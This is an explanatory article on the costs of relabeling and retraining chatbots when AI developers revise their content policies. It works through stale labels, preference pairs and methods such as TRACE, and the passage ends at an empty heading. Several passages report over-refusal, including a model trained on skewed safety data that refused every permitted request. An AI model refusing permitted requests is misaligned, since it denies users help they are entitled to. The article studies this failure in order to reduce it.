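# Relabeling and Retraining Costs When AI Content Policies Change

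## How a content policy becomes model behavior

Chatbot companies decide in advance which requests their language models should answer, refuse or handle with care. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, write these decisions down in policies and then train their models on examples and scores that follow the policies. Both companies revise their policies. After a revision, some of the training material still reflects the old rules, and the developer has to replace it or work around it.

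*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes human safety data as often costly and slow to collect, and notes that it can go out of date as guidelines change. Several newer training methods are said to make updates cheaper. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a written rule becomes trained behavior, because a policy enters training at several points and takes a different form at each.

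### Content policy and behavior policy

A content policy is a written classification of requests that defines which kinds count as unsafe. A behavior policy sets out in writing how the model should respond to each kind. Mu and colleagues take both policies as given, the product of deliberation among stakeholders. Their example content policy covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and divides each into finer categories. They call it simplified, since a production policy would need many more areas, but consider its level of detail realistic.

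The behavior policy then assigns a response type to each category. Mu and colleagues use three types. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal is longer and more careful. For example, when someone asks for methods of self-harm, the model acknowledges the person's emotional state but declines to give the methods. The third type is to comply with the request. The table combines the examples in OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a public summary of the same work, with one borderline category from the paper.

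| Request category | Response type |
|---|---|
| Criminal hate speech, instructions for violent crime, extremism | Hard refusal |
| Requests for self-harm advice or instructions, admissions of self-harm | Soft refusal |
| Classifying text about harmful material, without writing any new harmful text | Comply |
| Benign requests | Comply |

The third row is there because models sometimes refuse requests that the policy allows, which is called over-refusal. For example, a forum moderator might paste in a hateful message and ask which rule it breaks. The message contains many of the same words as requests the model should refuse, so a model trained only to refuse when it sees those words is likely to refuse the moderator too. The content policy therefore needs categories for both the permitted and forbidden requests at each boundary.

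The content policy is a function $c$ from requests to categories, and the behavior policy is a function $b$ from categories to response types. The right response type for a request $x$ is $b(c(x))$. A developer can change either function without changing the other. For example, it can redefine "hate speech" while still answering hate speech with a hard refusal, or it can keep the definition and ask for a different style of refusal.

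### Three stages of training

Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and follows no particular policy. Mu and colleagues describe a production setting in which the developer periodically fine-tunes such a model to fit an updated specification, the document that states how the model should behave. The standard pipeline has three stages. The running example is a user who asks for methods of self-harm, a request that calls for a soft refusal under the policy.

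Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developer collects demonstrations, which are example conversations that include the answer the model should give, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. For the self-harm request, the developer needs a refusal demonstration, which pairs the request with the sympathetic refusal that the model should learn. Whoever writes the demonstrations receives the policy as instructions. In the standard pipeline, those instructions are not part of the training data, so the model can learn the rule only from the pattern that the finished answers have in common.

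Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model whose job is to score answers. Its training data consists of preference pairs: two answers to one request, with a label saying which is better. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each answer $a$ to a request $x$ a number $R(x,a)$, and the developer tunes it so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,a) - R(x,a'))}}$$

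matches the labels as closely as possible. If one answer scores two points above another, the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the difference in scores matters, so the reward model contains no list of rules. It contains a tendency to score some kinds of answers above others, which it picked up from many separate comparisons.

Here the policy enters as labels, which again depend on written instructions. The developer's researchers have to write rules specific enough that different annotators, the people who judge the answers, reach the same verdict, often with worked examples. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for scoring answers to requests that call for a hard refusal, on a scale from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement that the model can't comply gets a 7. Each undesirable trait, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by a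 point, and an answer that contains the disallowed content gets a 1.

Gaps in the instructions also affect the labels. In one experiment, some annotators ranking answers to self-harm requests favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other regions. The annotators were presumably thinking of what would help someone near them. A reward model trained on enough of these rankings would favor the US number for users everywhere, even though no one had written that rule.

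Much of the data used in these first two stages does not reflect any safety policy. Mu and colleagues begin with "helpful-only" demonstrations and comparisons. For the comparisons, annotators ranked answers only by how useful they were to the user, and none of the requests were for unsafe content. The data that reflects the content policy is added separately, and a policy revision mainly affects that data.

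The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers to a pool of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters toward the answers that scored higher. The policy affects this stage through the choice of prompts and through the reward. Mu and colleagues used 6,700 safety-relevant conversations, some ending in unsafe requests and others in borderline or ordinary ones, and they relied on a moderation model, an automatic detector of unsafe content, to find and label such prompts. That detector is itself based on some content policy, which may be out of date. In the standard pipeline, the reward model stands in for the written policy, which nobody consults at this stage.

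A developer can also use the written rules more directly in RL by turning them into scoring rules. A grader, which is a language model that judges answers against a written rule, applies them while the model trains. Mu and colleagues do this with their rule-based rewards, partly because converting rules into labels and then fitting a reward model to the labels can lose information.

### Specifications as training material

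The policy can also enter training as text. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced *Claude's Constitution*, a long document, written for Claude, about the values and behavior the company wants from it. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of its training process. Its uses include producing synthetic training data and ranking responses, according to Azar's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic also treats the document as the final authority, with which all its other guidance and training should agree, so a change to it can require the company to check all the rest.

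OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people (employees, users, outside researchers and policymakers) instead of for the model. It covers the behavior OpenAI wants but not how to train for it. OpenAI can still use specification text in training, notably through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the specification and reason over it before answering.

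Editing a policy, whatever its form, does not change a model that has already finished training. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to be zero to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and it warns that training may lag behind an update. It also says that models may not match the Spec because training can accidentally teach something contrary to it and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can learn to give the right outputs in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

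### How often the documents change

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, and its public repository dates the second release to 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists further updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The revision of 29 October 2026, released with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized the guidance around five general values. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), and replaced it in January 2026. Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its products. One version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June 2024, and the changes in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) followed on 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API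 Usage Policy*, an entry on a site that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

These dates roughly indicate how often the rules behind the training data change. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction, so rules can change with no public trace. Some public revisions also change no rule. In the 2025 update to its usage policy, Anthropic rewrote the passage on law enforcement for clarity and stated that what was allowed and prohibited had not changed. The usage policy is also only indirectly connected to training, because it binds customers and not the model.

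Developers give several reasons for revising their policies, most often new capabilities. After releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI added principles to the September 2025 Spec for agents, which are models that take actions in the world as well as answer questions. At about the same time, Anthropic added a section on malicious attacks against computers and networks, citing a year of rapid progress in agents, including its own coding tool Claude Code. OpenAI explained its October 2026 revision more broadly, saying that smarter models take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions do not address.

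Better models can also make old guidance unnecessary. In August 2026 OpenAI deleted advice written for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One deleted rule told the earlier models to show their work before giving the answer to a hard calculation. Current models learn to do this in reinforcement learning without the rule.

Policies also change when users behave differently or when developers notice behavior they had missed. Mu and colleagues list shifts in user behavior and growing capability as causes of outdated safety data. The October 2025 Spec looks like a response to such shifts. OpenAI extended the self-harm section to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section meant to keep people who treat the assistant as a companion from becoming isolated or emotionally reliant on it. Two months later it added principles for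 users aged 13 to 17, under which the right answer can depend on who is asking. The simple $b(c(x))$ can't represent this because it depends only on the request.

Other revisions loosen a rule to reduce over-refusal. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, committed the company to letting people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Anthropic had for years barred customers from using Claude for any lobbying or campaign content. After users said the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic narrowed it in 2025 to uses that deceive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. That changed the classification $c$. OpenAI's September 2025 revision instead changed $b$ by replacing the old refusal style with "safe completion", which OpenAI expected to make answers near a safety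 boundary more helpful and transparent.

A developer that revises its content policy can update a model trained on the old one in three ways. It can collect new demonstrations and preference labels that follow the revised policy and train the model on them. It can edit the scoring rules that a grader applies to the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Or it can have a language model generate training data from the text of the revised policy and train on that.

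## What a policy revision does to existing labels

All three methods start with a model, and usually data, that followed the old policy. Some of that data is still correct after a revision, and how much depends on what the developer changed.

### Stale labels, mistaken labels and drift

A label is right only relative to a policy. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small language model for labeling content, describes policies that are each clear but contradict one another, so the same content gets different labels under each. A stale label is a demonstration or preference label that was right under the old policy but is wrong or uninformative under the new one.

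Let $c_1$ and $b_1$ be the old content and behavior policies, and $c_2$ and $b_2$ the new ones. A refusal demonstration for a request $x$ was right if $b_1(c_1(x))$ was that kind of refusal, and it is stale if $b_2(c_2(x))$ requires a different answer. A preference label is stale if the old policy ranked the winner $w$ above the loser $l$ and the new policy ranks $l$ above $w$ or gives no reason to prefer either.

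A mistaken label was wrong when the annotator gave it and would usually be wrong under any policy. For example, no sensible policy would ask for the rankings that favored a US suicide hotline for users everywhere. Better instructions would have prevented that error, but even correct labels become outdated when the rule behind them changes.

Drift is a change in what users ask. The policy stays the same and the old labels remain correct, but fewer of the labeled examples resemble current requests. The remedy is to collect new examples, since relabeling the old ones would produce the same labels.

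Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, measures these problems separately. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set of posts that the company's experts relabel whenever a content policy changes. The difference between each post's old and new labels is the effect of the revision alone. To catch drift, the company keeps the policy fixed and tests its labeling model on the newest posts. To find labeler error, it compares ordinary labelers with the experts. If the labelers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misreading of the policy.

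Unless the same people, or equally careful ones, do both rounds of labeling, the count of stale labels will be too high. Mu and colleagues had both humans and an automatic system assign response types to the same prompts under one fixed policy. The two agreed on 85% of the prompts the system marked comply, 90% of those it marked hard refusal and 96% of those it marked soft refusal. If a developer had a model re-sort requests that humans had sorted, about one in eight would therefore change category even without a policy revision.

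Researchers also call data stale when the model has improved but the standard has not changed. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in translation at Amazon, where the available preference data consists of human corrections to an older system's output. Each correction is still better than the output it replaced, but a newer model often translates better than the corrected text, so training it to imitate the corrections can make it worse. A refusal demonstration can have the same problem if it follows the current policy but reads worse than what the current model would write by itself.

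### Five kinds of revision

According to *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a revision to a moderation policy can add labels, move the boundary of an existing label, or change the outcome for a kind of content. For a chatbot, the first two change the content policy $c$, while the third mostly changes the behavior policy $b$.

Stale data is easier to find when only $b$ changes, because every request keeps its category and the developer can look up the affected examples by their category tags. If $c$ changes, the tags may be wrong, and a person or a model has to reread the requests to find the affected answers.

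A change of refusal style is the simplest case, because the model still refuses the same requests. All the refusal demonstrations in the affected categories become outdated, because they show the old wording. Preference pairs are less affected. A pair in which a refusal was preferred to an answer with disallowed content usually keeps its order, but a pair that compared two refusals may not. Mu and colleagues told annotators to mark down refusals that were too wordy, and a new rule asking the model to explain its refusals would reverse some of those rankings.

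When a revised policy allows more, the correct label for some requests changes from "refuse" to "comply." *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user with severe anxiety who asks how to start feeling better. The old policy had the model decline and point to a professional. The new one allows supportive advice, such as breathing exercises, with suitable caveats. Old refusal demonstrations now train the model to over-refuse, and Mu and colleagues saw frequent over-refusal from a model whose reward model they had trained on outdated safety data. The developer can limit the search for outdated examples to the category it used to refuse, since all the newly allowed requests come from there.

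Existing labels are harder to clean up when a policy narrows a permission. In another test by Sen Sharma and colleagues, the old policy barred specific medical advice, and the new one also barred any discussion of alternative medicine or homeopathic remedies. Demonstrations that discuss these topics now show the model breaking the rule, and in a preference pair, an answer that won because it was thorough may now be the worse one. These examples are scattered through data collected without safety in mind. In the human-data baseline of Mu and colleagues, safety data made up about 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the preference data, so a newly forbidden request would most likely be in the rest, which was collected only for helpfulness.

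Splitting a category makes its tag too coarse. Suppose a developer splits a single self-harm category, as Mu and colleagues do, into admissions and requests for instructions, both of which call for a soft refusal. Each request would need a new tag, but every demonstration and preference label would still be right because both categories have the same response type. If the developer later gave them different response types, the answers in at least one category would also become outdated, and the developer could not find them using the old tag.

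Adding a category to a policy makes some existing labels wrong, because nobody checked for that category when the labels were assigned. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies advertising review at Tencent, where new rules have covered ads that exploit parents' worries about school results and ads that provoke anxiety about looks. An older ad promising six years of elementary math in 15 days may be labeled "compliant" because it broke none of the rules that existed then. Training on these labels alongside a few new ones teaches the model both to approve and to reject such ads. For a chatbot, the old data would contain ordinary, helpful answers to requests that now belong in the new category, and few or no examples of the response the developer now wants.

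Real revisions combine these types. In its August 2026 update to the Model Spec, OpenAI clarified its principles on how models relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A developer would have to work out separately how each change affects the labeled data.

Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNote, and expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A revised policy with four exemption rules changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. A classifier they had fine-tuned with the policy in its training context lost about 12 points of precision and 11 of recall after the change. They built the collection around a single disputed topic to study a policy change, so 20% is not a typical rate, but it shows that a few exemptions can change a large share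 of the labels in the area they cover.

### Four cases for a preference pair

A demonstration contains one answer to check against the new policy, but a preference pair contains two, and the developer has to judge each separately, so there are four possible results. Sen Sharma and colleagues judge both answers this way in TRACE, their method for updating a trained model by reusing its old preference data.

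| Old winner under the new policy | Old loser under the new policy | Status of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Violates | Complies | Reversed |
| Violates | Violates | No acceptable answer in the pair |
| Complies | Violates | Stands |
| Complies | Complies | No ranking |

TRACE puts the last two cases together. In their slides for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that a pair in which both answers comply gives no new preference signal, so they group it with the pairs to retain. This is reasonable within TRACE, which uses retained pairs only to keep the model close to its earlier behavior. It would be a mistake for a developer fitting a reward model, because the previously rejected answer would keep getting a lower score based on a rule that no longer exists.

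The yes-or-no verdict also loses some information when both answers violate the policy, since a judgmental refusal, for example, may still be better than an answer with disallowed content. But a reward model learns only score differences, so such a pair can teach it which bad answer is worse, not how a good answer should score.

### The False Dichotomy

When a policy revision makes the old winner in a pair wrong, the old loser does not necessarily become right. Both may be wrong, because they are only two of the many answers the model could have given. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the mistaken assumption that the loser becomes right the False Dichotomy. A developer might make this error by checking only the old winners and swapping the two answers wherever a winner now violates the policy. This takes half as many judgments as checking both answers and leaves no pair without a label.

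To build comparison data for a request that calls for a hard refusal, Mu and colleagues might generate one ideal refusal, two flawed ones (judgmental or illogical, for example) and one answer with the disallowed content. Leaving aside the comparison between the two flawed refusals, that gives five ranked pairs. If a revision then allows the request and the formerly disallowed answer is acceptable, all three refusals become violations, so the preferred response in every pair is now a violation. Swapping the preference corrects the three pairs in which the acceptable answer had lost. In the other two, an ideal refusal had beaten a flawed one, and swapping the preference would train the reward model to favor judgmental refusals over polite ones.

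### An invented example: health advice

In this invented example, the model refuses all specific health advice under the old rule. Under the new rule, it gives general health information and declines only to diagnose an individual or tell someone what dose to take. The developer has 10,000 preference pairs, 1,500 of them about health.

In 900 of these, the label must be reversed. In a typical example, the user asks what usually helps with a tension headache. The old winner is an apology and a refusal to give health advice. The old loser lists rest, water and ordinary painkillers, and includes advice on when to see a doctor. The new rule allows this information, so the refusal is now an over-refusal and the old loser is the better answer.

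Another 200 pairs have no acceptable answer. For example, a user writes that they get a headache every afternoon and asks what the common causes are. The old winner refuses, which the new rule no longer permits. The old loser tells the user that they have migraines and names a drug and a dose, which is both a diagnosis and dosing advice. A good answer would describe the common causes without deciding which one applies, but neither response does this.

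In 150 pairs, the label stays the same. For example, a user gives their weight and asks how many tablets to take for back pain. The response preferred under the old policy declines to set a dose and suggests asking a pharmacist, while the rejected response gives a number. The revision did not change the rule on dosing, so the original ranking is still correct.

In the remaining 250 pairs, the policy no longer determines which answer is better. In one, a user describes a rash and asks what it is. Both answers decline to diagnose it, but the one labeled worse also lists common causes of rashes, which the old policy counted as specific health advice. Both answers comply with the revised policy. Most people would probably find the longer one more useful, but that is a new judgment, and the old label favors the shorter one.

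Of the 1,500 health labels, 1,350 are stale, or 13.5% of the whole set. The False Dichotomy shortcut would swap 1,100 pairs, including 200 in which the previously rejected response also violates the new rule. It would leave the other 400 unchanged, including 250 that still favor the bare refusal. After this repair, 450 of the health labels, or 30%, would still train the model in a wrong or unsupported direction.

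### Boundary cases missing from the old data

Even after perfect sorting, the old pairs lack requests that the developer had no reason to collect. The old rule separated health advice from everything else, but the new rule draws a distinction within health advice. For example, a parent might copy out the dosing chart from a medicine box and ask which row applies to a child who weighs 14 kilograms. The chart is general information, but the answer is an individual dose. Under the old rule the model refused both kinds of request, so annotators never had to compare careful answers to questions like this.

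Ordinary checks of a dataset's coverage may miss this gap. Tian and colleagues divide content into 256 clusters by meaning, count how many clusters their reference set includes, and send experts the posts that look least like those already in the set. This works well for finding a neglected topic, but health would not look neglected here because the data already has 1,500 pairs on it.

The balance of the repaired data could also well make the model too willing to suggest doses. The data has 900 pairs in which answering beats refusing and 150 in which declining beats answering, a ratio of six to one. Mu and colleagues had the opposite imbalance in their first set of human data, which had three times as many examples that favored a refusal as examples that marked one down. The resulting model refused every permitted request in their evaluation. The invented data would not necessarily produce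 an equally extreme result.

New pairs near the revised policy boundary would help with both problems. Before annotators can label them, someone has to decide how the model should respond to the parent with the dosing chart, because the revised rule doesn't specify this.

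## Relabeling with new labels or reused old ones

After a developer decides what the revised policy requires, it needs training data that follows the policy. The supervised route replaces the data but keeps the same training stages. The developer can have annotators label new answers, have a language model label them according to the new policy, or keep its old preference pairs and work out what the model should now learn from each one.

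### New human labels

Mu and colleagues collected human safety data to train a model for comparison with their rule-based rewards, and the process took a lot of work. They sent their 6,700 safety-relevant conversations to annotators who knew both policies and had spent several months labeling similar requests under similar instructions. For each request, the annotator sampled four answers from a model trained only for helpfulness and rated each from 1 to 7. Annotators tried to spread the ratings widely, resampling answers if necessary, and could use system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) to get a perfect refusal. They then supplied an ideal answer, either copied from the samples or written from scratch, which Mu and colleagues counted as a 7.

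This procedure produces data for two training stages. Each request and its ideal answer form a demonstration, and the ratings yield preference pairs. For example, four answers rated 7, 5, 3 and 1 make six pairs. The annotators would have given almost 27,000 ratings over the whole set.

The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on this data refused every permitted request. It also got a perfect safety score, as any model that always refuses would. The problem came from the instructions, which asked for diverse answers but didn't specify how many permitted requests should have a refusal among their answers. Only a third did. Since the training set had as many hard-refusal requests as permitted ones, favored refusals outnumbered marked-down ones by three to one.

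The resulting reward model scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. Refusals are easy to produce and scored well on nearly any request, so RL pushed the model toward refusing everything. The imbalance had this effect even though safety data was only 1% of the reward model's data.

Mu and colleagues made the repair without collecting new ratings. For every permitted request, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from a hand-compiled list of about 50. A refusal is the wrong answer to any permitted request, so they could rank it low based on the request's category, without anyone reading the pair. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but human evaluators found that it still refused about 15% of permitted requests.

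A developer that loosens a rule could use the same trick, with a stock refusal as the losing answer for each newly permitted request. The trick is less useful when a rule tightens. A stock refusal can be the winning answer if the new policy asks for a hard refusal, but somebody has to write each soft refusal because it has to respond to what the user wrote.

Mu and colleagues also audited a sample of the labels every week. When they found a gap in the instructions, they revised the instructions and explained the change to the annotators. At one point they had to define "diverse" with examples. New instructions do not correct the labels that annotators have already given, which the developer may have to discard or collect again. The rankings that favored a US suicide hotline were one such problem. Developers discover other faults, including the model that refused everything, only after RL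 has finished.

Mu and colleagues tested whether a developer could save money by collecting far fewer labels. They cut the human data to 518 answers, the number that their own researchers had labeled by hand for the rule-based method, and kept the sample balanced across content categories and behaviors. In their mid-sized models, the combined score for safety and avoiding over-refusal fell from 85.7 to 81.5. The share of answers to hard-refusal requests that had the ideal style fell much further, from 93.8% to 1.2%. A model trained on no safety data scored 0%. Mu and colleagues suspect that 518 answers were too few for the reward model to learn where the refusal boundary lies. They were evidently too few for it to learn style either, so even a revision that changes only the wording of refusals may need thousands of new labels if the developer relies on this pipeline.

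### Labels from a model that reads the new policy

OpenAI announced in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) that GPT-4 could cut the time needed to change a content policy from months to hours. Policy experts first label a small "golden set" of examples under the new policy. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguous definitions, clarify the policy and repeat the process. Once they are satisfied, GPT-4 can label content in bulk, and the developer can train a smaller model on its labels.

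OpenAI argued that people interpret a long policy differently and that some take longer than others to absorb a change, while a model applies the new text immediately. This also matters for chatbot training, because annotators with months of practice learned the old rules. But OpenAI was describing content moderation, where the labels train a classifier that sorts users' posts, and the "hours" it cited don't include retraining a chatbot. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found that the technique beat moderators with light training but fell short of experienced ones. That ranking is probably out of date because language models have improved so much since then.

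Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, tested model labels by using them to replace the human labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, while keeping its requests and answers. They used GPT-4 to draft 100 safety rules. For each pair of answers, a small model called the Rule Adapter picks the five most useful rules. Llama 3 70B, a larger open model, then rates both answers under those rules, and the answer with the higher average rating is labeled as preferred.

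The Rule Adapter favors rules on which the two answers differ most. Let $\psi_i(a)$ be the rating, between 0 and 1, that answer $a$ gets under rule $u_i$. For a request $x$ with answers $a$ and $a'$, the method looks for the set $S$ of five rules that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Big( |\psi_i(a) - \psi_i(a')| + \gamma \, \mathrm{sim}(x, u_i) \Big),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the rule's topic matches the request and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. A rule that both answers satisfy equally well can't separate them. The similarity term keeps out irrelevant rules, such as a rule on sexual harassment when the user asks about putting out a fire.

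Li and colleagues trained one set of reward models on the new labels and another on the original human labels. They tested how often each model scored the right answer highest on a safety benchmark.

| Pairs used in training | Overall safety score, model labels | Overall safety score, human labels | Harmless requests, model labels | Harmless requests, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
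| 2,000 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | 93.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 | 94.0 |

The model labels produced a higher overall score at every size, but scored four to five points lower on harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the right answer is to help. The overall score obscures this drop because refusing is the right answer on 490 of the benchmark's 740 items. The labels from Llama 3 70B therefore made the reward model better at recognizing requests to refuse and worse at recognizing requests to answer, which is the opposite of what a developer relabeling to reduce over-refusal would want.

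The 100 rules are also general safety rules, not any company's revised policy. The Rule Adapter is a classifier that chooses from that fixed list, so adding a rule would mean retraining it. Li and colleagues built its training data from about 5,000 requests with answers from six models. Adding one rule the same way would take around 30,000 new ratings, although a model would do the rating.

### How well model labels match experts

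People who apply the same policy do not always agree, which limits how much agreement a developer can expect from a model. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged answers under one written safety policy, and all three agreed on 87.7% of the answers. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.786. It was 1.0 on two of the nine test sets and 0.475 on the hardest.

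Agreement between models is a good guide to which items are hard for people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by how much several language models disagreed about the right label. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time on the others. Researchers had coded these texts with expert-written codebooks, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbot policies. Still, comparing models' labels is a cheap way to find the cases that need a person.

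Some teams already divide the work this way. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety graders, starts its labeling with separate verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Unanimous verdicts stand unless a human auditor overrules them. Claude Opus 4.8 settles many of the rest, and humans work mainly on the samples with low agreement. In *Protect* (2025), which describes safety filters for business users, Gemini 2.5 Pro relabeled existing safety data and wrote an explanation for each label. The researchers repeatedly checked samples of its proposed changes.

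Models can agree on a label and still be wrong if they share a misreading. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, reports that in some comments the models assumed a reference to immigrants that wasn't in the text. They also applied the anti-immigrant label to comments that only called for stricter immigration policy, while the expert reserved it for comments that demean migrants as a group. Policy revisions often depend on distinctions this fine, as Anthropic's 2025 change to its rules on political content did.

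The same study had an expert relabel 120 comments that crowd workers had already labeled. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd had been unanimous and 71.8% of the others, or 88.3% overall. The overall figure mostly reflects the easy, unanimous comments because they outnumber the hard ones. A relabeling job has a larger share of hard cases because the developer sends out the requests near the policy line that has just moved.

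It also matters who the labelers are. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, derived labels from written policy rules and compared them with the judgments of workers from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Agreement averaged 81.6%. Some of the disagreements must be the workers' errors and some the benchmark's, but the average doesn't separate them.

Different models can also interpret the same policy differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that five models disagreed at high rates when labeling two public safety datasets, though all five are now old and three were small Qwen models. The paper proposes building a model of each annotator to recover the policy the annotator applies in practice. A developer could use this to check whether a labeling model follows the revised policy or some other standard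 it learned in training.

Another check is to reword the policy without changing its meaning and see whether the verdicts change. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), three people compared rewritten policies with the original on six points, including the exceptions, the scope and the default decision. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. A labeling model that fails this kind of test could change labels after routine edits that should leave them all as they were, such as Anthropic's 2025 rewording of its passage on law enforcement.

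### Reusing the old pairs

TRACE, the method of Sen Sharma and colleagues, requires less work from a model than full relabeling does. It uses the original preference pairs, the model trained on them and the text of the new policy. A grader marks each answer in a pair as compliant or not, which sorts the pairs into the four cases described earlier. Pairs whose ranking has flipped go into a reversed group, pairs with no acceptable answer go into a suppressed group, and the rest are retained.

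Each group gets its own training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. TRACE has no separate reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs directly, and it keeps a frozen copy of the old model for reference. For an answer $a$ to a request $x$, let

$$r(a) = \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being updated and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical and $r(a) = 0$. It rises when training makes the answer more likely. Write $w$ for the old winner, $l$ for the old loser, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

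A reversed pair gets the loss

$$L_{\text{reversed}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(l) - r(w)]\big).$$

This has the same form as the reward-model formula, with the old loser now in the winning position. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly a pair's effect on training fades as $r(l)$ rises above $r(w)$, and the released code sets it to 0.3. The loss starts at 0.69 and drops to 0.05 when $r(l)$ is 10 above $r(w)$, at which point the pair has almost no further effect.

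For a suppressed pair, the loss pushes down the probability of both answers:

$$L_{\text{suppressed}} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r(w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r(l)\big).$$

This formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so TRACE has an optional variant in which a person or a language model writes a corrected answer $c$, and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta\,[r(c) - r(w)])$. Writing these corrections adds annotation work, but only for the pairs with no acceptable answer.

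Retained pairs hold the model in place. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen model and the updated one, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which TRACE computes along the text of the old winner. It is zero at the start and grows if the updated model drifts from its old behavior on those requests. The total, as Sen Sharma and colleagues give it in their conference slides, is

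$$L = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reversed, suppressed}} w_i L_i + \alpha \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{retained}} L_{\text{retained},\,j},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the released code.

The impact weight $w_i$ estimates how much training on one pair helps the whole update. Let $J$ be a loss that measures how far the model is from the new policy overall, let $g_J$ be its gradient, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair $i$'s own loss. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each of the model's parameters $\theta$ increases. One training step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, and $J$ then changes by approximately

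$$J(\theta - \eta g_i) - J(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_J, g_i \rangle.$$

If the inner product $\langle g_J, g_i \rangle$ is large and positive, a step on pair $i$ also lowers $J$. TRACE uses this inner product as the pair's weight. The 2025 preprint applied weights only to suppressed pairs. The conference version, *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), weights the reversed pairs too, sets negative weights to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. Three pairs with inner products of 2, −1 and 1 would get weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The algorithm computes the weights once, from the old model, and doesn't update them during training.

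To compute $J$, the algorithm draws a small batch of pairs, 100 in the released code. One third are retained pairs in their old order, and one third are reversed pairs in their new order. For the rest, it takes requests whose old answers both violate the new policy and ranks a randomly chosen compliant answer from the dataset above the old winner. This part of the batch is a crude measure of progress because the compliant answer was usually written for a different request, and a model that answers a question about headaches with a reply about tax law has not followed the health policy.

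In the invented health example from the previous section, the grader would give 20,000 verdicts on 10,000 pairs. TRACE would reverse 900 pairs, suppress 200 and retain 8,900. The retained pairs would include the 250 health pairs in which both answers comply but the old winner only declines to diagnose. On those requests, TRACE would keep the model giving its old, unhelpful answers. From the 200 suppressed pairs, the model would learn to avoid both the refusal and the unlicensed diagnosis, but it would see no example of a good answer unless the developer paid for corrections.

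### What the grader has to decide

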